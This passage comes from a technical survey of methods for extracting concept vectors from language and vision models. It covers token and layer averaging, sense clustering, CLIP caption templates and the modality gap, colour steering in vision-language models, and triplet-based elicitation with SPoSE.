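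Averaging over layers 9–18 added one more point. Using 50 sentences instead of ten didn't help. Under the same settings, the score was 44.4 with 50 sentences and 44.9 with ten.

### Tokens and layers in other models

The last token may not always work better than the mean of a word's tokens. Bommasani and colleagues found the mean best even in GPT-2, which is a decoder. However, they tested words from standard similarity ratings, and many of these are common enough to be a single token, so the choice would have mattered less. In an encoder, the embedding of each token can include information from all the others in the word, and Oneata and colleagues used the mean for the encoder DeBERTa v3.

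Including tokens outside the word in the average is riskier. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained a probe to detect the concept of ambition in Llama-3-8B and ran it on 50 stories. When the probe was applied to the final token of each word, its output rose in sentences that expressed ambition and fell in the others. This pattern disappeared when the probe was applied to the average of all tokens up to that point, because most of them had nothing to do with ambition.

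The best layers also differ between models. Vulić and colleagues recommended averaging over the lower layers of BERT. The results for DeBERTa v3 are consistent with that advice, with selectivity on McRae×THINGS at 45.5 for the average of layers 0–6 and 31.4 for the final layer. In Gemma-2B, the upper half did better. With the mean over tokens, layers 9–18 scored 46.6 and layers 0–9 scored 41.8.

Testing layers on the model at hand is better than copying a layer number from another study. The words used to choose the layer should be different from those used to report the result, since picking the best of 60 layers on the test words inflates the score. Without labelled words, an average over a broad band of middle layers is a reasonable default. However, hidden states often grow longer with depth, so a plain average gives later layers more weight unless the researcher first scales each layer's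 vectors to a common length.

### Natural or generated sentences

C4 and similar collections supply natural sentences, but they contain too few for some rare words. Oneata and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to write short sentences about each object, which cost $26 for the whole set. Generated sentences are available for any word and can specify the intended sense. However, their content depends on what the generating model tends to write about the object, and they may resemble one another more than natural sentences do.

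Similar openings are a particular problem in a decoder. If 50 sentences all begin "The aardvark", the hidden state at "aardvark" is the same in every one. Sentences are more useful if the word comes late and the text before it varies. A lack of variety could be one reason why 50 generated sentences did no better than ten.

Sentences can also state the attribute being probed. If a probe tests for sourness and one of the sentences is "She winced at the sour taste of the lemon", the hidden state at "lemon" may contain "sour" because the word appears earlier in the sentence. To test for this leakage, Oneata and colleagues asked GPT-4o to avoid the attributes they had recorded for each object. Selectivity fell only from 44.4 to 43.8. This suggests that leakage explains little of the score, although GPT-4o was only asked to "try to avoid" the listed phrases and could have used a synonym. In an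 encoder, the hidden state could also reflect clues after the word, as in "The lemon was sour".

Wang, Bouraoui and colleagues (2021) ran a stricter test in *Deriving Word Vectors from Contextualized Language Models using Topic-Aware Mention Selection*. They replaced the target word in each sentence with BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word, and averaged the hidden states at that position. On an extended version of the McRae norms, the smaller BERT model scored an F1 of 54.6 with the word hidden and 52.9 with it visible. The larger model scored 52.0 with the word hidden and 54.3 with it visible.

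The sentences predicted properties about as well with the word hidden as with it included. Leakage explains only part of this, because a model can infer "banana" from "he peeled the" and then draw on what it has learned about bananas. But if hiding the word leaves a probe's score unchanged, the score is poor evidence about the representation of the word itself.

### A skewed collection

Wang and colleagues point out that Wikipedia often mentions bananas in connection with farming and exports. An average over random mentions may therefore capture little about bananas being curved, yellow and sweet. To address this, they sampled evenly across topics. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together in documents, to describe each Wikipedia article as a mixture of 25 topics. For each word, they chose the few topics that accounted for at least 60% of its use, up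 to a maximum of six, and took 100 mentions from the articles most typical of each topic. They averaged the mentions within each topic and then combined the results across topics.

Compared with using 500 random mentions, giving every topic the same weight raised the smaller BERT's F1 on the McRae norms from 52.9 to 60.8. Weights learned for the task were often no better, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the more balanced sample. However, the same change lowered the smaller RoBERTa's score from 56.5 to 50.3, although RoBERTa did benefit when the word was hidden.

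The right balance of sentences also depends on the purpose. For a study of financial news, the sentences about banana exports would be appropriate. A researcher should at least read a sample of the sentences for each word, which would show, for instance, that most mentions of "property" in a collection concern real estate.

Rare words usually have fewer retrieved sentences to average. An average over three sentences keeps much more of what is particular to those sentences than an average over 50, so rare words may look unusual for reasons unrelated to meaning. Vulić and colleagues used the word alone when they found no sentences, but this puts vectors from two methods in the same set. If the rare words matter, it is safer to use the same number of sentences for every word and, if necessary, to generate sentences for the whole set.

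### When one word has several senses

Bricman found at least three groups in the state cloud for "plant" in BERT. To identify them, he applied K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages, and read the contexts nearest to each centre. One cluster was about vegetation, such as a plant soaking up sunshine. Another was about the act of planting, and the third was about factories, including one with infected computers.

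An average over all these occurrences describes none of the three senses well. Suppose the centres are (6, 0, 0) for vegetation, (0, 6, 0) for planting and (0, 0, 6) for factories. If a collection of novels uses the senses 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the average is (3, 1.8, 1.2), which has a cosine of 0.81 with vegetation. If business news uses them 10%, 10% and 80% of the time, the average is (0.6, 0.6, 4.8), which has a cosine of only 0.12 with vegetation. The two averages for "plant" have a cosine of 0.48 with each other, though they come from the same model.

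Even for words with one main sense, averaging discards most of the variation between occurrences. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that, on average, a single vector can explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states in any layer of ELMo, BERT or GPT-2. That variation includes differences in meaning as well as irrelevant detail from the sentences.

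The most reliable way to separate a word's senses is to use text in which people have already labelled them. *Homonym Identification using BERT* (2021) averages a word's embeddings separately for each sense labelled in SemCor. Sense-labelled collections are small, and their senses may be finer or coarser than the researcher needs.

Clustering works without labels. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) collected up to 200 occurrences of each word from the British National Corpus, divided their hidden states at BERT's layer 8 into five clusters, and averaged each cluster. Every word gets five clusters, however many senses it has. Hierarchical clustering, which merges the most similar occurrences step by step, doesn't need a fixed number of clusters, but the researcher has to decide how different two groups must be to stay separate. It worked well for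 "magazine" in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), producing four clear groups, with the sense of a storage place well apart from three related senses, such as the organisation that publishes a magazine.

With several vectors per word, comparing two words requires a new rule. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) uses the highest cosine between any cluster centre of one word and any centre of the other:

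$$\text{maxsim}(a,b) = \max_{j,t}\ \cos(\mathbf{a}_j, \mathbf{b}_t)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_j$ and $\mathbf{b}_t$ are the centres for words $a$ and $b$. In the example, if "factory" has a single centre at (0, 0, 6), its maximum similarity to "plant" is 1, whereas its cosine with the average from the novels is 0.32. A maximum over many pairs can also be high by accident, so a word with more clusters tends to look similar to more words.

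An option that takes less work is to separate occurrences by part of speech, which software can tag automatically. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, tested this with static embeddings. They trained one set on ordinary Wikipedia text and another on text that treats "run" the verb and "run" the noun as different words. In one setting, the split raised the correlation with human ratings of verb similarity from 0.270 to 0.303. Averaging the separate vectors into one vector per word lost about three-quarters of that gain. For "plant", this approach would separate the verb from the noun, but it would still group the vegetation and factory senses together.

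Topics can partly separate a word's senses. Wang and colleagues' vectors for "cell" were closest to words like "lymphocyte" in medical articles and "electrode" in articles about energy. But topics also produced different vectors for "sky", which was close to "underworld" in ancient history and "ionosphere" in physics, although its sense is the same in both.

Bricman's hierarchy of concepts became considerably worse when it was built from K-means clusters instead of whole state clouds. If a researcher wants only one sense, it is usually simpler to select sentences that express it than to cluster everything and look for the right group.

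### When a template is enough

Embedding 5,000 words with a template takes 5,000 short model runs, while averaging over 50 retrieved sentences per word takes 250,000 longer runs, plus the search for the sentences. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the small gain from averaging may not justify the extra computation in large studies.

In one comparison, the template even outperformed averaging over sentences. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, over many trials, which words in a list were most related to a given noun. From each model's answers, they calculated a similarity score for every pair among 5,000 common nouns, then correlated these scores with the cosine similarities between the model's hidden states for the nouns. The average correlation was 0.43 with the template that Tikhomirova and Wulff used and 0.35 with averages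 over 50 sentences. The correlation was highest about 30% of the way through the layers with the template and about 72% with the averages.

Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging does worse than the template because it mixes senses and topics. That may be only part of the reason, since the template's vectors also agreed better with FastText, whose vectors mix all of a word's senses. The questions put to the models also resemble a template, because they present the noun in an instruction instead of a natural sentence. Vectors taken from the wording of those questions did even better, at 0.46.

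The two studies also use the vectors differently. A linear probe can give little weight to the parts of a vector that reflect leftover topics from the sentences, but cosine similarity counts every part. So averages may be better for training probes, and templates for comparing whole vectors, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

A template is a sensible choice for comparing many concepts quickly if their names are unambiguous or adding a category makes them so. Retrieved sentences are worth the effort if the concept is a particular sense that a short prompt can't specify, or if the question is how its meaning varies with context. If it is unclear which applies, a researcher can extract representations for a hundred of the words both ways. If the probe scores or nearest neighbours that matter for the study hardly change, the template is good enough for the remaining words.

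## Extracting concepts from images and joint image–text models

A researcher can apply the retrieval method to photographs instead of sentences. With a joint image–text model such as CLIP, they can also put the word into a caption, such as "a photo of bread", and use the caption's embedding. The image and caption embeddings share a space but lie in different parts of it, which complicates comparing them.

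### Averaging photographs

Oneata and colleagues averaged an image encoder's final-layer hidden states over all patches to get one embedding per photograph, then averaged over the photographs of each object:

$$\mathbf{v}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathbf{h}_{i,p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of photographs of concept $c$, $P$ is the number of patches, and $\mathbf{h}_{i,p}$ is the hidden state for patch $p$ of photograph $i$. The photographs came from THINGS, which has more than 26,000, or about 14 per object.

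Averaging over a whole image includes the background as well as the object, whereas in a sentence one can average over only the word's own tokens. When Oneata and colleagues trained probes for "has 4 legs" on Swin-V2 and on CLIP's image encoder, both probes classified a tablecloth as having four legs, probably because tablecloths usually appear on tables.

When no labelled collection covers a concept, a researcher can search the web for images. Ming and Li (2024), in *Understanding Retrieval-Augmented Task Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, retrieved images from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images, to help CLIP classify seven datasets. They searched either with a caption or with eight example photographs per class, and the photographs gave better results on every dataset. For example, the caption "a photo of a cellphone" returned phones of all kinds, but the dataset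 contained models from the early 2000s with physical keypads.

For concept extraction, that variety may be an advantage, because eight old phones are a poor sample of cellphones in general. But searching with CLIP's text embedding and then averaging CLIP's embeddings of the results is partly circular, since the search returns images that CLIP already places near the word. If a search for "crane" returns only birds, the average will not represent construction cranes.

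### Caption templates

CLIP's developers at OpenAI wrote 80 caption templates for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Researchers often use a subset of seven, which includes "a bad photo of the {word}", "art of the {word}" and "a origami {word}". The concept vector is the average of the text embeddings:

$$\mathbf{t}_c = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} e_{\text{text}}(t(c))$$

where $T$ is the set of templates, $t(c)$ is a template with the concept's name filled in, and $e_{\text{text}}$ is the text encoder. To classify a photograph without any training examples, one picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the photograph's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification, and its accuracy is a rough test of the text vectors.

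Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, ran this test with SigLIP 2 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's original class name alone | 81.1% |
| Improved class name alone | 83.4% |
| "a origami {word}" | 79.9% |
| "itap of a {word}" ("itap" is short for "I took a picture") | 84.5% |
| Average of seven templates | 85.0% |

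The last three rows also use the improved names, which are less ambiguous and fit the photographs better. Changing the names gained 2.3 points, more than the 1.7 points from averaging templates, so it makes sense to choose a good name before writing templates. Templates that did badly alone, such as the origami one, still improved the average. Volkov and colleagues also tried classifying each photograph by its nearest embeddings among those from the seven templates and the bare name, without averaging them. This reached at most 84.4%, so the average worked better here than a set of exemplars.

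Relying on one template is risky. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) show a photograph of a dog that CLIP classified correctly with the template "a photo of a" but misclassified as a frog with "photograph of the". Changing the template can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%.

### Why text and image embeddings lie apart

In CLIP and similar models, all the image embeddings lie in one region and all the text embeddings in another. Researchers call this the modality gap. Suppose embeddings have four entries. The first is 12 for every text and 0 for every image, the second is 0 for every text and 12 for every image, and the other two depend on the concept:

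| Input | Embedding | Cosine with the text "bread" |
|---|---|---|
| Text "bread" | (12, 0, 4, 3) | 1 |
| Text "brick" | (12, 0, 4, −3) | 0.89 |
| Photograph of bread | (0, 12, 4, 3) | 0.15 |
| Photograph of a brick | (0, 12, 4, −3) | 0.04 |

The photograph of bread is closer to the text "bread" than the other photographs are, so searching photographs by text works. But in a set that contains both photographs and texts, the text "brick" is far closer to the text "bread" than the photograph of bread is. A cosine of 0.15 might mean that two texts are unrelated, but it doesn't mean that for a text and an image.

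The gap is surprising because training is supposed to bring each image close to its caption. Part of the explanation is that the training loss depends on how close an image is to its own caption compared with other captions. Suppose a gap vector $\mathbf{g}$ separates the images from the texts and is at right angles to the directions in which the embeddings vary. The squared distance from an image to caption $j$ is then $\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert^2 + d_j^2$, where $d_j$ is the distance in all other directions. The loss uses the share

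$$\frac{e^{-(\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert^2 + d_j^2)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-(\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert^2 + d_k^2)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{-d_j^2/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k^2/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The gap cancels out, so closing it would not reduce the loss.

The gap between image and text embeddings exists before training starts, because each untrained encoder maps its inputs to a narrow cone and the two cones point in different directions. Chowers and colleagues prove that if the starting clusters are tight and far apart, training first shrinks the variation along the gap. Under further assumptions, it then aligns images and captions in all the other directions and leaves the gap in place. This explanation is contested. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes experiments from which researchers concluded that neither the starting position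 nor differences in the data cause CLIP's gap.

Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured the gap between image and text embeddings in five CLIP and SigLIP models. A single direction accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and an embedding's position along that direction perfectly separated images from texts.

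The usual remedy is a form of baseline subtraction, with a separate baseline for each side. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses

$$\tilde{\mathbf{t}}_c = \frac{\mathbf{t}_c - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{txt}}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}_c - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{txt}}\rVert}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{img}}}{\lVert\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{img}}\rVert}$$

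where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{txt}}$ is the average over the 13,000 most frequent words in a set of image captions, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{img}}$ is the average over all images in the dataset. If the averages in the example are (12, 0, 0, 0) for texts and (0, 12, 0, 0) for images, the text "bread" and the photograph of bread become identical. As with baseline words, the averages should cover a wide range of concepts.

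Sharma and Saxena found that subtracting the averages raised zero-shot accuracy by 2.5 points and greatly improved searches of mixed sets of texts and images. But it slightly worsened ordinary searches for images by text or texts by image.

Deleting the gap direction from every embedding and rescaling the result to length 1 works worse. It lowered zero-shot accuracy by 9.1 points and the average recall of ordinary searches from 0.85 to 0.71. In a real model, embeddings on the same side of the gap differ somewhat along the gap direction, so deleting it shortens them by different amounts, and rescaling turns those differences into changes in the ranking.

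### Photographs or captions?

Volkov and colleagues also classified ImageNet photographs with SigLIP 2's image encoder alone, by finding the most similar labelled photographs and taking the most common label among them. The accuracy depended heavily on how many labelled photographs each class had:

| Labelled photographs per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% |
| 10 | 73.4% |
| 50 | 80.9% |
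| 250 | 84.3% |
| 500 | 85.4% |
| All (about 1,300) | 86.6% |

Captions gave 85.1% without any labelled photographs, so matching them took between 250 and 500 photographs per class. That range is for a method that keeps every photograph separate, and averaging the photographs might require fewer. *ProTPS* (2026) directly compared averaged image embeddings with CLIP's caption templates. The image averages did slightly better, at 69.9% against 68.3% with one encoder and 80.0% against 78.3% with another.

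Volkov and colleagues found large differences between concepts that the overall scores do not show. Photographs beat captions by 30–50 points for some classes, and captions beat photographs by as much for others. Captions tended to do better for classes whose members look very different from one another, a variety that a limited set of photographs may not cover.

Photographs are most useful when the model has barely learned the name. In *LiteEmbed*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) found that CLIP recognised no photographs for 24% of the regional Indian dishes they tested, including anarsa, a sweet. They adjusted the text input for anarsa until the caption's embedding was close to those of a few photographs, and accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. But when they did the same for malapua, a similar-looking sweet, accuracy on anarsa fell to 30%. The new vector for anarsa was also closest to savoury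 snacks that look like it, such as kachori, whereas the original had been closest to other Indian sweets.

A vector fitted only to photographs can capture how something looks but lose information about what it is. To reduce this problem, *LiteEmbed* also keeps the vector close to related categories, such as "Indian sweet", and away from lookalikes. With four photographs per class, it beat CLIP's captions by an average of 35.6 points across datasets of rare or recent classes.

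If both sources are available, it is usually worth combining them. In Ming and Li's experiments, retrieved images did much worse without the caption scores. In its simplest form, their combination amounts to using the concept vector

$$\mathbf{v}_c = \alpha\,\mathbf{t}_c + \gamma\,\bar{\mathbf{k}}_c$$

where $\mathbf{t}_c$ is the text vector, $\bar{\mathbf{k}}_c$ is the average embedding of the retrieved images, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights chosen on separate data. The gain can be small when both sources are already good. Volkov and colleagues used whichever classifier had been more precise for the class it predicted, and reached 86.9%, against 86.6% for photographs alone.

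A researcher with no photographs can generate images instead. In *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025), a language model writes prompts from the class names, an image generator produces pictures, and an image encoder embeds them. This also works for image encoders that have no paired text encoder, but the vectors depend on what the generator has learned about each class.

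### Comparing image and language models

Oneata and colleagues used their image averages and sentence averages to compare what the two kinds of models learn. The probes predicted the attributes in McRae×THINGS, the extended feature norms described earlier:

| Model | Training data | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, image encoder | Images with captions | 50.1 |
| Gemma-2B | Text | 49.8 |
| CLIP, image encoder | Images with captions | 48.4 |
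| Swin-V2 | Images | 47.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 44.5 |
| CLIP, text encoder | Images with captions | 43.0 |
| GloVe (one fixed vector per word) | Text | 39.1 |
| SigLIP, image encoder, untrained | None | 15.4 |

The differences among the top scores are too small to show that either kind of data is better. Changing the extraction method alone changed Gemma-2B's score by far more. Oneata and colleagues chose the best method for each language model but used the final layer for every image model, so a better choice of layer might raise the image models' scores. The untrained encoder's low score shows that most of what the probes found came from training.

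It is less clear what the probes detected. Nearly everything that tastes good is food, and food is easy to recognise in a photograph. Suppose a set of objects includes 100 foods, 80 of which taste good, and nothing else in the set does. A probe that detects only whether an object is food would find all 80 good-tasting objects, and 80% of its positive answers would be right, for an F1 of 89.

To see how common this problem is, Oneata and colleagues calculated the share of each attribute's positive cases that fell into a single broad category, such as food or animals. They correlated that share with the probe's selectivity for the attribute. The correlation was 0.594 for CLIP's image encoder, 0.561 for SigLIP, 0.545 for Swin-V2 and 0.543 for Gemma-2B. In all four models, probes tended to do better on attributes that coincide with a category. Even the untrained encoder had a correlation of 0.339.

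Individual attributes fit the same pattern. Swin-V2 scored 72.9 on "tastes sweet" and Gemma-2B 71.8. On "is dangerous", which applies to some animals, tools and vehicles, Swin-V2 scored 38.7 and Gemma-2B 51.0. These scores don't establish what the probes detect, since dangerous things may be harder to identify for other reasons. A more direct check is to train and test the sweetness probe on foods alone. If the new probe can't distinguish sweet foods such as cake from others such as cheese, the original was probably detecting whether something is a food.

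### Concept vectors for a model that never saw text

Many image models have no text encoder, so caption templates don't work on them directly. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, solved this by translating such a model's embeddings into CLIP's space. They passed ImageNet's training images through both image encoders and fitted a linear map that predicts CLIP's embedding from the other model's:

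$$\min_{W,\,\mathbf{b}}\ \sum_{x}\lVert W f(x) + \mathbf{b} - g(x)\rVert^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the other model's embedding of image $x$, $g(x)$ is CLIP's, and $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the matrix and the constant vector to fit. This needs no captions or labels, and the same map then works for any number of concepts.

The concept vector $\mathbf{t}$ comes from caption templates and CLIP's text encoder. For a context such as "in a tree", the researchers filled the templates with the name of every ImageNet class and averaged over all the classes so that no object dominated. They then ranked images by the cosine between $\mathbf{t}$ and each image's translated embedding. For "red food", American lobster was among the highest-ranked classes, and photographs of uncooked lobsters ranked last within that class.

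The map also gives a direction in the image model's own space. Without the rescaling that cosine involves, the score is

$$\mathbf{t}\cdot(W f(x) + \mathbf{b}) = (W^{\top}\mathbf{t})\cdot f(x) + \mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{b}$$

so $W^{\top}\mathbf{t}$ plays the same role as the weights of a linear probe. Moayeri and colleagues also tried fitting a map in the opposite direction, from CLIP to the other model, but it worked less well.

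With the translated embeddings, models trained only on ImageNet could perform zero-shot classification. On a task with 17 broad classes, such as salamander and turtle, models trained without labels reached 85%. In a few cases, a translated model beat the CLIP model that supplied the text vectors. But most models recognised digits little better than chance, perhaps because training on ImageNet rarely requires distinguishing them.

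In another test, the researchers computed scores for 28 attributes from a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and trained a linear model to predict one of ten classes from those scores alone. It was right 93.8% of the time, close to the 94.5% for a linear model given the correct attribute labels. The attribute scores themselves were less reliable, with an average AUROC of 0.8 when measured against the labels, where 0.5 is guessing. The linear model could still perform well because 28 inaccurate scores can together identify ten classes. An AUROC of 0.8 is good enough for sorting images by an attribute, but too low to rely on the score of a single image.

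The concept may be CLIP's rather than the image model's. CLIP's text encoder determines what "red food" means, and the linear map finds whatever in the image model best predicts it. A high score shows that the image model contains this information, but not that the model itself groups red foods together.

### Changing the colour a model reports

Today's multimodal chatbots usually feed an image encoder's output into a language model, so researchers can change a concept in the image's embeddings and ask the model what the image shows. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, did this with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They extracted vectors for six colours from computer-generated pictures of simple shapes on a white background, then tested the vectors on real photographs.

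They compared two ways of getting a vector from the image patch embeddings. The centroid method uses pictures of a single shape in many positions. It averages the embeddings of the relevant patches, subtracts the overall average and scales the result to length 1. The probe method trains a classifier to detect whether a colour is present in scenes with many shapes, and uses the classifier's weights as the vector. On new pictures of the same type, the probes were at least 99.6% accurate.

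To change red to blue, the researchers edited every patch embedding $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{red}})\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{red}} + (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{red}})\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{blue}}$$

This removes the red component and adds the same amount of blue. A patch with no red component stays the same, and there is no steering strength to tune.

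The test set had 60 photographs, ten per colour, each showing one main object. Changing each to the five other colours gave 300 trials. The researchers excluded photographs whose colour the model had named wrongly before the change, and counted a trial as a success if the model then named the new colour:

| Vector | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe, restricted by PCA | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
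| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The PCA row uses only the main directions in which the probe vectors differ from one another.

The probes detected colours almost perfectly, but in Qwen and Gemma their vectors hardly changed the answers. This could happen if, for example, one entry of an embedding records redness plus brightness and another records brightness alone. The best weights for detecting red are then (1, −1), because they cancel out the brightness. But the average red patch differs from the average patch by (1, 0), so adding (1, −1) would also change the brightness. Savietto and colleagues similarly suggest that the probes learned shortcuts. The two methods also used different training pictures, so we can't tell from the colour results how much of the difference comes from the method itself.

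Further tests on generated pictures used vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape, such as "red square". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the new object, no longer reported the old one, and still reported a third object that should not have changed. Centroids succeeded in 78.1% of trials with Qwen, 75.3% with Gemma and 35.9% with InternVL, while the probes succeeded in at most 2%. A simpler probe, which averaged over all patches, detected the combinations less accurately in Qwen (88% against 99.9%) but succeeded in 53.5% of the steering trials. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well its vector steers the model.

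Changing shapes in real photographs mostly failed. Centroids succeeded in 25.8% of trials with Gemma, 19.7% with Qwen and 1.1% with InternVL. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a colour looks much the same on a generated square as on a real flower, while a round swimming pool has little in common with a perfect circle on a white background. They also note that it is hard to generate pictures for abstract attributes.

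Text may be a better source of vectors for abstract attributes. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested vectors extracted from text alone. In PaliGemma2-3B, adding a spatial-relations vector to the question's hidden states raised accuracy on questions about where objects are in a picture. Accuracy rose from 76.0% to 83.3%, but only to 78.7% when the vector was added to the image's hidden states. In the larger PaliGemma2-10B, the same change to the question raised accuracy from 79.3% to 83.3%, and the change to the image lowered it slightly.

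## Asking the model about its concepts

Most methods for questioning a model come from psychology, where researchers have to infer people's concepts from their answers. The standard tasks are listing a concept's features, rating how similar two concepts are, and comparing three items.

### Features, ratings and triplets

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, gave all of these tasks to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They used 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians:

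| Task | Prompt | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Listing features | "List all the properties of {word}" | 30, each asked five times |
| Verifying features | "In one word, Yes/No: Are {word} {property}?" | 17,400 |
| Rating pairs | "How similar is {word} and {word}?", on a scale from 1 to 7 | 435 |
| Judging triplets | "Which is more similar in meaning to {anchor}?", with two options | 3,600 |

Like people's feature lists, a model's lists have gaps. GPT-3 produced 580 different features, but its lists filled only 786 of the 17,400 cells in the table of concepts and features. When the researchers asked GPT-3 whether each concept had each feature, it answered yes for 7,845 cells, or 45%. That seems high for a mixture of tools and reptiles, and the original lists had already wrongly included wings as a feature of an anvil. With each yes recorded as a one and each no as a zero, the similarity of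 two concepts is the cosine between their rows.

It may be safer to let people write the features and use the model only to verify them. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) did this for about 6.5 million concept-feature combinations. The researchers first compared several models and prompts with human judgments on 10,000 of these, so they knew how well their chosen method worked before relying on it.

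Ratings are the simplest task, but they depend on how the respondent uses the scale, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 3. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that triplets avoid this problem because the respondent only has to choose between items.

Models also seem to make comparisons more reliably than they estimate numbers. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correlations between medical measurements that an open-weight OpenAI model had learned. The researchers described three invented patients to the model and asked whether the third was more like the first or the second. All three had a value for one measurement, but only the third had a value for another, and the researchers calculated the correlation from how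 far this extra value shifted the model's choice. These estimates were much less noisy than the ones the model gave when asked for the correlation directly.

A triplet question can name an anchor, as in the table, or ask which of three items is the odd one out, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. In both versions, the other items affect which features matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato, which people might pair with milk if the third item is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine. A single triplet therefore provides little information about a concept, so one needs many, with the items in random order because models can favour an option for its position.

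### From triplet answers to coordinates

Zheng and colleagues developed a method called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding) to turn odd-one-out answers into coordinates. Each concept $i$ gets a vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ with no negative entries, and the similarity of two concepts is the dot product $S_{ij} = \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_j$. The probability that the respondent keeps $a$ and $b$ together and rejects $c$ is

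$$P(ab \mid abc) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ab}} + e^{S_{ac}} + e^{S_{bc}}}$$

The method then looks for the coordinates that minimise

$$-\sum_{\text{triplets}} \log P(ab \mid abc) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_f x_{if}$$

where $x_{if}$ is entry $f$ of concept $i$'s vector. The first term is large when the coordinates make the actual answers unlikely. The second is a penalty on large entries, which pushes any entry that doesn't help to predict the answers towards zero. The researcher chooses its weight $\lambda$ by testing on triplets left out of the fitting.

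Suppose the items are bread, cake, hammer and saw. They form four triplets, and in each one the respondent keeps the two foods or the two tools together. With two dimensions and $\lambda = 0.14$, the loss for some possible coordinates is:

| Bread and cake | Hammer and saw | Probability of each answer | First term | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 33% | 4.39 | 1.12 | 5.51 |
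| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 58% | 2.21 | 0.56 | 2.77 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 96% | 0.14 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 99.98% | 0.00 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

In the first row, all four items are in the same place, so the model's predictions are no better than chance. Separating foods from tools lowers the loss until the entries reach about 2, after which the penalty grows faster than the fit improves. The words "food" and "tool" never appear in the answers, so the researcher has to name each dimension by looking at the items that score highest on it, and another researcher might choose a different name.

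The restriction to positive numbers helps make the dimensions readable. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change any dot product, so (1.41, 1.41) for the foods and (−1.41, 1.41) for the tools would predict the answers equally well, but neither dimension would stand for food. SPoSE rules out this solution because of its negative entries, and the penalty also favours vectors with many zeros.

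Zheng and colleagues applied the method to 1.45 million human answers about the 1,854 THINGS objects. They started with 90 dimensions, and 49 remained. On average, about 39 dimensions had a close match between any two runs with different random starting points. It is therefore worth fitting the coordinates several times and ignoring dimensions that appear in only one run.

For questions with an anchor, researchers often use a different model, based on distances:

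$$P(j \text{ is closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \frac{\mu + d_{ik}^2}{2\mu + d_{ij}^2 + d_{ik}^2}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$, and $\mu$ is a constant that allows for inconsistent answers. Suresh and colleagues used this approach. It does not restrict rotation, so the distances are meaningful but the individual dimensions are not.

The number of answers needed grows much more slowly than the number of possible triplets. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 128 objects and 30 dimensions required at least 26,900 answers, or about $nd\log_2 n$ for $n$ objects and $d$ dimensions. By the same formula, all 1,854 THINGS objects with 66 dimensions would need about 1.3 million answers, out of more than a billion possible triplets.

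### 4.7 million questions about objects

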